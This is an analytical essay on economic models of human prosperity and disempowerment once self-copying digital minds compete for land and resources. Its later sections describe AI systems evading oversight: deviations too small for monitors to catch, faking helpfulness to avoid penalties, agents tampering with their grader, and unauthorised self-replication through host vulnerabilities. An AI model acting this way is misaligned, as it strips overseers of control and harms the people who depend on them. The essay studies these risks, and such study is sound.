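The main objection to Korinek's model also concerns human behaviour. In the worked example, a rise in income makes the human population grow until everyone is back at subsistence. But in modern societies, people have generally had fewer children as they became richer, so humans may not be Malthusian agents.

Korinek's 2019 slides include a version of the model that allows for this:

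$$L_h' = \min\left(1, \frac{x_h}{s_h}\right)(1+n)\,L_h$$

If people consume at least what they need to subsist, the population grows at a rate n that does not depend on income. If they consume less, it shrinks in proportion to the shortfall.

This version removes the prediction that human landowners will end up at subsistence. Suppose the human population in the worked example stays at 1 after the machines arrive. Machines still multiply until the wage is 0.1, but the rent now goes to far fewer people, so each person's income is 14.9 units, nearly 15 times what they need.

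The objection does not affect the fall in wages, which depends only on machines multiplying whenever they can earn more than their upkeep. Ownership also remains important, because low birth rates cannot save people whose income is below the subsistence cost. If humans own nothing and earn 0.067, the formula cuts their population to a fifteenth of its size in each period, which would reduce eight billion people to one after nine periods.

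Low fertility that keeps n negative would also eventually reduce the human population to zero, even if humans owned everything and lived in luxury.

Falling birth rates may also be temporary. Children often inherit their parents' way of life, so groups that have many children become a larger share of the population. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would reach eight billion in just under 300 years. Many would leave the community or change their habits long before that, but a small, fast-growing group could still bring back Malthusian growth among humans. This would take centuries, though, while a digital population can double in months.

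## Could humans live on what they own?

Unlike horses, humans would enter a digital economy owning almost everything in it, including the land, the chip factories and the firms that run the digital minds. Hanson and Caplan both think this could keep humans comfortable after wages collapse. Caplan wrote at Econlib in 2011 that he and Hanson had almost completely agreed in conversation, and he summed up their view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The phrase refers to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make resources more plentiful.

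In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares humans to retirees. Workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would destabilize the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they have retired friends and relatives. Emulations might hold back for the same reasons. In a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson likened living among superior robots to choosing a country to retire to, where a retiree worries less about the neighbours' values than about whether they respect property. In a 2016 review at Econlib, Caplan complains that Hanson undersells this future by calling humans "marginalized". He writes that nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets.

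The reply doesn't depend on humans keeping most of the wealth, since a small share of a vast economy can still be a large sum. Humans could live without wages or charity if their income from property kept up with the price of necessities.

### How long would a fortune last?

Suppose every investment returns 12% a year. For land, 2% comes from rent and 10% from its rising price. The economy also grows 10% a year, and most goods stay at the same price. Humans spend 4% of their wealth each year, so it grows 8%.

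They get richer every year in clothes, medicine and entertainment, but each year they can afford about 2% less land. If they start with M times the wealth they need to secure enough land to live on, the margin lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{g_{\text{land}} - g_{\text{wealth}}}$$

years, where the two g's are the growth rates of land prices and human wealth. A thousandfold margin lasts ln(1,000)/0.02, or about 345 years. (The formula assumes continuous growth. Compounding once a year gives 376.) By then, human wealth has grown a trillionfold, and its owners can no longer afford the land that feeds them.

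Small changes in spending make a large difference.

| Share of wealth spent each year | What happens to a thousandfold margin |
|---|---|
| 1% | Grows without limit |
| 2% | Stays the same |
| 3% | Lasts 691 years |
| 4% | Lasts 345 years |
| 7% | Lasts 138 years |

Humans who spend no more than the 2% they earn in rent never fall behind, but those who spend more do, even if growth stops. If land prices levelled off and every investment returned only 2%, people who kept spending 4% of their wealth a year would lose 2% of it a year, and they could then buy less and less of everything.

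Few people have a thousandfold margin. The median American household has about $190,000, or roughly $77,000 per person, which would buy about 27 times one person's 0.2 hectares of cropland. At a gap of two percentage points, that margin lasts 165 years. But a jump in the price of land could reduce it more than a century of that gap would. In the earlier example of orbital electricity, a solar firm would pay up to $8,760 a year for a hectare. At a 2% rental yield, the hectare would cost $438,000 and one person's plot nearly $88,000, which is more than the typical American could pay unless their other investments also rose in value.

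A family that grows its own food on its own land avoids this danger, because the land's price doesn't affect how much it can grow. But a higher price can raise the family's property tax. A 1% tax on that hectare would be $4,380 a year, about eleven times what a farmer would pay to rent it for crops today, so the family would have to rent out or sell part of the land to pay it. Inheritance also divides land. If each couple leaves its land to three surviving children, who each marry someone with an equal inheritance, land per person falls by a third each generation. At that rate, a family that starts with a thousand times the land it needs has no surplus after about 17 generations.

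### Patience and accurate beliefs

The arithmetic assumes that humans spend too much. Economists have a theorem about who overspends in the long run. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies an economy where traders who differ in patience and beliefs trade forever. In each period, one of several possible states of the world occurs, such as a good or a bad harvest. Markets are complete, so traders can buy a claim that pays out in any one state they choose. Total resources may vary but never exceed a fixed limit.

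Each trader i has a discount factor β, the weight given to the next period relative to this one, and believes that state k has probability p<sup>i</sup><sub>k</sub>. The true probability is p<sub>k</sub>. Blume and Easley define the trader's survival index as

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{p^i_k}$$

The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth, and is zero if they are exactly right. The theorem is that consumption goes to zero for any trader whose index is below the highest in the market.

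To see why, take a human h and a digital mind m. Each arranges their spending so that, by their own beliefs and patience, no further trade would make them better off. This ties together their marginal utilities u′, the extra satisfaction each would get from one more unit of consumption. Over a long time t, and ignoring chance fluctuations,

$$\frac{u_m'(c_m)}{u_h'(c_h)} \approx \text{constant} \times e^{-(s_m - s_h)t}$$

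If the digital mind has the higher index, the ratio of its marginal utility to the human's shrinks towards zero. The digital mind's marginal utility cannot itself approach zero, because its consumption is limited by the economy's total. The human's marginal utility must therefore rise without bound, which happens only as the human's consumption approaches zero.

Suppose a human and a digital mind both have accurate beliefs, but the human's discount factor is 0.97 a year and the digital mind's is 0.99. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in which marginal utility is one divided by consumption, the human's consumption falls by about 2% a year relative to the digital mind's. If the human starts out consuming a thousand times as much, the digital mind catches up in 338 years.

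Mistaken beliefs can be as costly as impatience. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, and bets on it once a year, falls behind at almost exactly the same 2% a year. If they bet once a day instead, and both sides are equally patient, the thousandfold advantage disappears in eleven months. Minds that think and trade faster could offer many such bets.

Humans could avoid that loss by not betting against better-informed minds. In the version with logarithmic utility, a trader who adopts the market's odds keeps a constant share of wealth, provided they are as patient as everyone else. Copying the most successful investor is riskier. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, analyses a market where two equally inaccurate traders keep overtaking each other. Someone who copies whichever is ahead always switches a little late, and the resulting losses eventually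 ruin them even when trading is free.

No such trick makes up for impatience. The traders in the theorem knowingly and voluntarily sell claims on the distant future because they would rather have the money now. The outcome is Pareto efficient, as is the famine in Coles and Hammond's model.

Even so, few people would knowingly plan to starve. If the model's humans valued only what they consumed above subsistence, and began with enough to cover subsistence forever, the theorem would apply only to the excess. Their consumption would fall to the subsistence cost and stay there. But this case describes one person who lives forever. In a real family, one generation spends the money and a later one runs out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they did not live long enough to spend.

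The theorem can fail if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley describe a trader whose excessive optimism leads them to save too much, and who comes to dominate a market that contains better-informed people. Their companion article, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), finds that attitudes to risk can also affect whether traders survive in such markets. Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a claim that pays out if a firm not yet founded takes over an industry not yet invented.

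The result can also fail when growth is rapid, which matters more here. Massari cites work by Yan showing that in a growing economy, survival depends partly on attitudes to risk, because they affect how much people save. A textbook formula shows how this might work. Someone's consumption grows at (r − δ)/θ, where r is the return on investment, δ is their impatience and θ measures how strongly they prefer a steady standard of living. If r is 12% and δ is 2%, a digital mind with a θ of 1 lets its consumption grow 10% a year, while a human with a θ of 1.25 chooses 8%. The human is as patient and well informed as the digital mind, and the gap arises only because the human expects to be much richer later and wants to enjoy some of that wealth now.

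People whose share of total resources goes to zero end up with nothing if the total is fixed. In a growing economy, they may lose only the ability to afford goods such as land, whose price grows with the economy.

Nobody knows whether digital minds would be more patient than humans. Thompson expects them to be, because a mind with backups has no natural lifespan. The theorem also covers only digital minds that own something, and an AI system that belongs to a firm has no savings. The patient investor who outlasts everyone else might be a family trust rather than a digital mind.

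### Heirs or aristocrats?

Trammell and Patel expect the winners to be human. They argue that fortunes in today's economy partly limit their own growth. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich build up capital, each unit earns less and wages rise. Once machines can replace the worker, extra capital keeps its value, and whoever saves most keeps pulling ahead. The most successful investors would also need to take the right amount of risk, since a cautious investor's wealth grows too slowly and a reckless investor goes bust. A formula called the Kelly rule gives the level of risk that maximises long-run growth.

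Entrepreneurship would also stop reducing inequality. New firms now make fortunes for their founders, which keeps families with inherited wealth from owning everything. Trammell and Patel think this will end when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital" that families own and pass down. After that, a family could still squander its money but could never earn it back.

Humans as a group own everything, but this is little comfort to most people because ownership is unequal. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. The middle class mostly owns houses, which Trammell and Patel consider among the worst-placed assets to gain from automation. The best returns may also be out of reach, since private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000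 to 19%.

Trammell and Patel are more reassuring about land. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and they expect that share to stay low for a long time, though it would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so many homeowners who feared the Malthusian outcome could buy far more land than they need, as long as they did so before everyone else tried to.

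Beren Millidge (2024), an AI researcher, doubts that human owners would keep their position. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and were best placed to make the huge investments industry needed. Within one or two centuries they had only minor influence, even in countries that had no political revolution.

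Part of the explanation is that new forms of capital, such as factories and railways, grew much faster than farm rents. Most of the gains went to newcomers who built up a first mill or mine by reinvesting the profits. Aristocrats could not have protected themselves by buying a little of everything, because much of the growth was in firms that outsiders could not invest in. An index fund today similarly misses most start-ups because it holds established companies. Landowners also could not set rents high enough to capture the industrialist's profit, because they knew what a field could yield but not what a factory on it could earn. AI systems that run businesses humans do not understand could build up savings of their own in the same way.

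Millidge concludes that incumbents must eventually lose out unless they capture 100% of new value. Even if only 1% leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the newcomers reinvest it and the leaks add up. That is true in the very long run, but over shorter periods the outcome depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, growing about a thousandfold. Humans start with all the capital and reinvest all their gains. A fixed fraction of the growth on human capital leaks to AI systems, which keep all the growth on their own capital.

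| Leak | Human share after ten doublings | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 times |
| 90% | 0.25% | 2.6 times |

With a 1% leak, the economy would have to double 138 times to halve the human share, and it would reach the limit of the Sun's energy long before that. Millidge's case therefore depends on the historical claim that incumbents capture less than half of new value. If land prices rise as fast as the economy, the amount of land humans can afford falls in proportion to their share. With a 50% leak, after ten doublings humans would be 58 times richer but could afford only about an eighteenth as much land.

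Trammell and Patel's point about entrepreneurs is the best reply to Millidge. If humans own the AI founders, all the founders' profits go to humans. This reply depends on the law continuing to treat AI systems as property, which is close to Korinek's first condition, that machines have no property rights. A contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* sided with Millidge in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, predicting that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero because AI systems will have better information.

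The aristocracy is also an awkward precedent for the Malthusian argument. British landowners fell behind partly because land became less important, especially when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents from the 1870s. In the Malthusian scenario, land becomes the scarcest resource. Aristocrats whose land stayed scarce did very well, and the families that own large parts of central London are still among the richest in Britain. Millidge allows that humans might live in great abundance while their share shrinks. On that view, their main loss is control over the future.

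### Losing property within the law

All these calculations assume that humans keep legal title to their wealth. In his review, Caplan disputes Hanson on this point, arguing that emulations could run so fast that many generations of them would pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the risk would be around 40% a year.

That figure implies about 100 generations a year. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, which would mean about 40 generations of 25 years each. The annual risk would then be 18%, and expropriation would still be more likely than not within four years. The calculation assumes the same risk in every generation, but a legal system that had lasted for centuries of the emulations' time might be becoming more stable. Caplan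 does not expect expropriation either, because he thinks buyers would select docile emulations. But in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, he repeats the warning for emulations with ordinary human psychology, who would vastly outnumber a group that held most of the wealth and contributed nothing. Hanson's own reassurance covers only a short period, since he told MIT that the age of emulations might last only a year or two and that he did not know what would follow.

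Hanson's main defence is that robbing humans would endanger everyone's property. Some historical evidence supports this, but a legal system can also single out one group. In 1290, Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took their houses and the debts others owed them, without making the property of Christian landowners any less safe.

Owners can also lose property without having it seized. An annual wealth tax of 2% would create the same two-point gap as overspending, and so would an adviser who charged 2% in fees or steered clients into slightly worse investments. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone will get the best AI investment advice they can afford, but owners who cannot follow the advice cannot easily tell whether it serves them. Millidge notes that shareholders already have little control over managers, who know far more about the business, and expects the problem to get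 much worse when the managers are smarter and faster than the owners. Fraud is illegal, but a fraudulent sale stands until somebody proves the deception, and humans might need another AI system to do that.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state might stop helping people because governments serve their citizens partly out of a need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines staffed the police and army, a government would lose little by neglecting its people. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Redistribution would not solve this, in their view, because people who lived on payments from the state would have even less leverage over it.

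British landowners went through a version of this. They had once controlled Parliament, but as more people got the vote, it lawfully raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans are rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Even without competition for land, the first could lead to the second if firms stopped maintaining supply chains for human customers who had become a tiny part of the market. A billionaire could pay for a private farm and clinic, but someone with a modest portfolio depends on millions of other customers to keep a drug factory open.

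Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power without being useful, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. They suggest that societies could find ways to spread enough of that ability to give everyone a say. The *Gradual Disempowerment* contributor objects in a comment that engineered diseases threaten humans more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government would want to shrink a population able to do serious damage. The objection seems stronger than the suggestion.

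In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the whole scenario as technologically deterministic. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence speeds up the next, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people act on what they expect to happen. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose their livelihoods can organise, strike or vote for restrictions long before they lose them.

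This is a good reason to doubt a quiet, steady decline. It is less clear that humans would still have their property when the conflict ended. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mostly to argue that it would backfire. A backlash works best while employers and governments still need people. Humans might also be divided, since people with neither shares nor land have little reason to defend the property of those who have both.

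### Would a greedy AI leave owners anything?

Thompson's argument that a greedy superintelligence would rather tax humans than loot them does not depend on goodwill or a friendly government. In the model, humans produce zinc. The AI can steal all of it now, which gives it S this year but only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce little. Or it can tax them and collect T every year. It does better by taxing if

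$$\delta\,(S - s) \ge S - T$$

where δ is its discount factor. Suppose stealing yields 100 now and 5 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 30 a year. The AI prefers to tax if δ is at least 0.74. At 0.95, the tax is worth 600 in total and the theft only 195. Patience, which wears down human wealth in Blume and Easley's model, protects humans in this one.

In other versions, humans have more options. If punishing theft leaves them better off than tolerating it, the AI trades honestly. If they can flee to a rival AI, each AI takes only a little because taking more would drive them away. And if the AI has just one chance to steal, humans can produce only what they need to live until it pays them in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that has not been produced. Thompson concludes that an AI can take everything only if punishment, escape and patience all fail.

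But these humans are producers, unlike retirees living on rent. Suppose the AI wants a human's land, which yields 100 a year whoever owns it. S and s are then both 100, so the left side of the inequality is zero, and the AI prefers theft to any tax below 100, however patient it is. Landowners also cannot threaten to produce less, because the land already exists. Thompson answers that humans would still have a comparative advantage in some work, but the value of that work might not cover the cost of feeding them.

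Moving assets out of reach would protect investors better than landowners. An investor can move money to a place with safer laws, and rival AIs might compete to attract it. Land best protects humans from rising land prices, but it is the easiest asset to seize because it can't be moved. Landowners would have to rely on thieves being punished, and once humans are too weak to do this themselves, other digital minds would have to do it for them. Those minds might do so if they also owned land and thought that whoever took a human's land could take theirs next.

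## Does competition favour machines that serve themselves?

Whether other digital minds would defend human property depends on what those minds are like, which their designers may not fully control. A firm can build a digital mind that helps people, but if helpful minds spread more slowly than self-serving ones, their share of the total will shrink.

### What natural selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: new individuals resemble earlier ones, individuals differ from each other, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires DNA or anything alive. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions.

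Resemblance between generations is the easiest condition for AI systems to meet. A firm can copy a model exactly, and even a model trained from scratch reuses much of the design and data of earlier ones. AI systems can also pass on what they learn, which animals cannot do through their genes. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), calls this Lamarckian evolution, whereas Darwinian evolution only selects among existing variants.

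It is more doubtful that AI models vary enough for natural selection to act on them. Ten thousand copies of one model are identical, so selection cannot favour one over another. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that many modern AI models are monolithic and cannot generate heritable variation by themselves. Copying errors add little, because a firm can check that a copy matches the original bit for bit. Most variation comes from rival firms training different models and customers adapting them. Firms also borrow each other's improvements, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, expect to mix the lines of descent and weaken natural selection.

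AI systems differ in how far they spread, since firms run popular models on far more chips and retire the ones that sell badly. So far, people have made nearly all of these choices.

Researchers have also tried to meet the conditions for selection without people doing the choosing. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a small language model, built from a "genome" that a leading AI model had written, copied itself and passed variations on to its copies. It copied itself too accurately for selection to improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a less accurate copier to test for selection.

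If AI systems meet the conditions, selection could act quickly. Lo and Zhao count 25 to 120 cycles of training and deployment in one human generation. If a variant spread 5% faster than its rivals in each cycle, its numbers relative to theirs would grow more than elevenfold in 50 cycles.

### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models this process in a competitive market. Firms combine machines with electricity, whose total supply is fixed. Each machine lasts one round. Its software determines how much of its output goes into new machines and how much into consumer goods. Every new machine carries a copy of that software. People own the firms and the electricity. They cannot rewrite the software, but they can always unplug a machine.

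Suppose the economy has 100 units of electricity, and H machines using E units of it produce 4HE/(H + E) units of output. With 100 machines, output is 200. Half of it replaces the worn-out machines and people consume the other 100, which is the most they can get. With 300 machines, output is 300, but replacing the machines takes all of it and people get nothing.

An efficient machine makes one copy of itself and one unit of consumer goods per round. A variant then appears that makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods. The outcome depends on what buyers can see.

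If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, each type of machine can have its own price. Suppose buyers will pay nothing for the variant. A firm running it earns 0.9 units of goods per machine but pays 1 for electricity, so the firm does better to unplug it, and the variant dies out. But if buyers could tell the machines apart and still paid the same for both, firms would have no reason to unplug the variant, and it would spread.

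If buyers cannot see the software at all, both types cost the same and get the same electricity. The variant then grows 10% per round, going from one machine in a million to one in a thousand in about 73 rounds. The economy can settle only at 300 machines. Each then gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one copy, so no variant can copy itself faster. A machine that made consumer goods would leave fewer copies and disappear.

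The famine in Coles and Hammond's model was efficient, in that feeding the hungry would have left someone else worse off. Here, people as a whole could have 100 units of goods but get none. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets reach efficient outcomes.

### Why small deviations escape

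Real buyers would know something about a machine without knowing everything. In Ely and Szentes's last case, buyers see an estimate of how many copies a machine's parent made, with some random error. Suppose they scrap every machine whose reading is too high to have come from an efficient parent. If a variant makes a fraction d of extra copies, it grows each round by a factor of

$$(1+d)\times(1-\text{chance of being caught})$$

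Suppose the error is at most 10% in either direction, and its likelihood falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 10%. An efficient parent can then produce a reading of up to 1.1, so a variant that makes 1% extra copies is caught only if the error exceeds 9%. The chance of catching a variant that makes a small fraction d of extra copies is 50d², which is 0.5% in this case.

| Extra copies | Chance of being caught | Growth per round |
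|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 2% | 2% | Just under 1 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.001 |

Halving the deviation halves the variant's advantage but cuts its chance of being caught to a quarter. For a small enough deviation, the advantage therefore always outweighs the risk of being caught. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect readings, however accurate, and that the only stable equilibrium again leaves humans consuming nothing.

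The theorem describes where the economy can settle, but not how long it takes to get there. In the example, the fastest variant that escapes takes about 140 rounds to double. If the readings were accurate to within 1% instead of 10%, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds. Good monitoring could therefore delay the bad outcome for a very long time, though not forever.

The proof also depends on the assumption that the largest errors are the rarest. This is reasonable, because large errors are rare in most real measurements. But if every error up to 10% were equally likely, a variant making 1% extra copies would get caught 5% of the time and would die out.

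Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the model, suggests other ways to avoid this outcome. Rising costs could stop machines from multiplying, it says, but in the model the fixed supply of electricity already makes each extra machine less productive, and consumption still falls to zero. Its better suggestion is that people could offer machines a richer set of contracts than "destroy it if detected". That might work for a digital mind that responds to rewards, but it would not affect Ely and Szentes's machines, which follow a fixed program.

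The model's final state is also strange, because machines and electricity both have a price of zero and firms make no profit. The owners of the electricity would lose nothing by cutting it off. No single firm in the model has a reason to do so, but a government that saw consumption fall year after year presumably would have one.

### Helping people as insurance

Ely and Szentes's machines gain nothing from being useful unless the price system rewards them for it. Lo and Zhao describe another reason for AI systems to help. Copies in the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so one flaw or power failure can stop them all at once. If people restore the copies that have helped them, helping people insures a lineage against such failures.

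In each cycle, a failure hits the lineage with probability p. A copy can help people, which costs it a fraction c of the resources it would otherwise put into replication, or it can keep everything for itself. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-serving one with probability 1 − s. The capacity of people to restore copies is h<sub>H</sub>, and the lineage's capacity to recover by itself is h<sub>A</sub>. The share of helpful behaviour that gives the lineage the fastest long-run growth is

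$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left[(1-s)+\frac{h_A}{h_H}\right]$$

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose each cycle has a 5% chance of failure, helping reduces growth by 10%, people judge perfectly, and the lineage cannot recover alone. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, when it loses everything. One that always helps gives up 10% of its growth in every normal cycle. The best mix is half helpers and half non-helpers. Lineages with this mix outgrow the others even if no copy understands why.

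| How accurately people judge | AI's own recovery capacity, relative to people's | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0 |

The last two rows mark the model's two thresholds. If people's judgements are no more than about 74% accurate, selection eliminates helping even when AI cannot recover without people. If AI's own recovery capacity reaches about 53% of what people can provide, helping disappears even when people judge perfectly. Both thresholds become stricter when failures are rarer, so more reliable AI systems would have less reason to help. With a 2% chance of failure, helping survives only if people's judgements are about 86% accurate and AI's own capacity stays below about 20% of theirs.

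People can improve on this by rewarding helpers in normal times too. If they judge perfectly, a reward worth 10% of a copy's normal resources makes up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection then favours lineages that always help. But people can give such rewards only while they have resources to give.

Lineages might also invest in recovering on their own. In the example, each unit of resources spent on helping yields 10 units of recovery after a failure. If better technology meant that a unit spent on a lineage's own backups yielded 11, the lineage would do best to switch entirely. It would then stop helping abruptly, perhaps with little warning for the people who relied on its help.

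### How human numbers fall to zero

In the earlier example, humans needed 40% of AI activity to benefit them, and 35% was not enough. Human numbers can therefore fall to zero even when AIs still give some help. Lo and Zhao also prove that two ordinary processes can remove helping altogether.

In one scenario, the AI population grows. People can restore only a limited number of copies after a failure, so each copy can expect less help as the population grows. AI's own capacity to recover then matters relatively more, until it passes the threshold and helping stops, even though the technology has not changed and people judge as well as before.

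The other process is free riding among people. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits, including people who don't check. In the model, people who check have slightly fewer surviving descendants than people who do not, so checking dies out, and then helping does too. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Inherited differences between people would take many generations to have this effect, but it could happen much sooner if customers leave the checking to others.

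Either process drives the human population to zero if AI can outgrow humans without their help and if a wholly self-serving AI population would make human numbers shrink.

Chance also affects the outcome. One set of 1,000 simulations used the same starting point, with human capacity to restore AI growing with the human population. In 52% of the runs, helping reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. Early failures favoured humans because they slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to expand. Humans thrived in one run with five failures in the first generation and died out in another with only one.

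AI that cannot recover at all without people cannot drive them to extinction, because its own numbers fall with theirs. In a simulation of this case, only 20% of AI behaviour was helpful, when humans needed 32%, and both populations repeatedly shrank and recovered. Dependence prevents extinction here but does not make AI any more helpful, and people would still suffer during each decline.

Lo and Zhao examine whether people could deter self-serving AI with a penalty that reduces how many copies a system can make when evaluators judge it self-serving. Suppose the evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and that helping people reduces a system's copying by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping the evaluators' control by 20%. A penalty below about 12% is then too weak to change anything. Above about 56%, faking becomes the best strategy, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest helpers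 by mistake but never penalise good fakers. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Even successful control might not last. Suppose it ended and people did not favour helpful systems in any other way. If always helping shrank a lineage by 5% per cycle relative to self-serving ones, it would fall to about 8% of its former relative size after 50 cycles.

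### Which model is closer to the truth?

In Ely and Szentes's model, even the smallest error in judging machines eventually leaves people with nothing. In Lo and Zhao's, some helping survives even when people misjudge a quarter of cases, at least while AI cannot recover alone. The results differ mainly because the models treat small deviations differently. Ely and Szentes's buyers find it much harder to catch a machine that diverts 1% of its output than one that diverts 10%. Lo and Zhao's people recognise every self-serving act with the same accuracy, so a lineage gains nothing by being subtle, and one that commits half as many such acts loses half as much help.

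Developers could test which assumption is more realistic by training some models to divert 10% of their resources, others 1% and others 0.1%, then measuring how often auditors caught each group without knowing which was which. If the chance of detection fell in proportion to the amount diverted, Lo and Zhao's assumption would be the better one. If it fell faster, small deviations would have the advantage that Ely and Szentes describe.

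The source of the deviations also matters. Ely and Szentes give the example of an error in uploading software to new machines, which a firm could prevent by checking each copy against a master. This check would not catch a deviation that arose in training, because there is no correct original to compare a new model with.

The most important fact for Lo and Zhao's model is how far AI can recover without human help. Software can already restart other software after a crash, but people still build and repair the chip factories and power stations. The model also requires copies in a lineage to act independently. If they all behaved alike, the lineage could not spread its risk across different behaviours, and selection would generally favour lineages that either always helped or never did.

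Neither model predicts when any of this would happen. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and they assume the harm to human population growth instead of deriving it from prices, wages or land.

### Wild animals or livestock?

Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He argues that firms and armies will adopt whichever AI systems perform best, and that systems with weaker rules have more options. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding AI can, and can also break the law when that helps it. Firms that use it grow, competitors imitate them, and the law-abiding systems disappear. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe, because developers replaced programs whose rules they could inspect with neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand.

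In this argument, "selfish" describes any behaviour that helps an AI system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. By that definition, much of the behaviour in Malthusian competition is selfish, even if every digital mind involved is honest and polite.

Hendrycks doubts that the forces that make animals cooperate would protect humans. Animals help those who return the favour, but humans would eventually have little to offer AI systems. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems are far more closely related to each other than to humans. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that do not, but a group of AI systems alone would outcompete one that also had to support humans.

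Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that dogs do too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and gentleness, and often kill the ones that attack people. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody controls which ones reproduce. Hendrycks, they argue, uses a broad definition of selection to show that it will happen, then predicts the results of selection that nobody controls. People decided what to build, test and release between GPT-4 and GPT-5, rather than leaving the models to compete in the wild.

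Commercial competition need not favour dangerous products either. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish those airlines. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses. They are less worried that nobody fully understands how AI works, since farmers bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

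An AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders, but Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already. Natural selection could produce selfishness only if the trait built up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no compelling reason to expect that. Ely and Szentes's model offers a reason, since each step can be too small to detect. Designers might still notice the accumulated change if they kept comparing new systems with the original ones.

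Boudry agreed in a letter that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh ask for a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need controls on copying.

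Boudry and Friederich make the stronger case about current AI. But the comparison with livestock is less reassuring about displacement than about rebellion. Breeders select animals for their own benefit and may not care about their neighbours. In the Scottish Highlands, domesticated sheep replaced tenants. An obedient AI system could likewise outbid a tenant for land on its owner's behalf, and its obedience would protect only people with a say in what it does.

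### If AI systems control their own copying

Domesticated animals become feral when they escape and start choosing their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think the same could happen to AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, and they agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. A growing population would need much more than a copy on a stolen computer, because it would have to keep paying for hardware and electricity or keep stealing them.

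Self-directed copying would remove the main safeguard in each model. In Ely and Szentes's model, people could no longer unplug a machine that made too many copies. In Lo and Zhao's, evaluators could no longer limit a system's copies by penalising it. A lineage that could also replace its own hardware would not need people to restore it.

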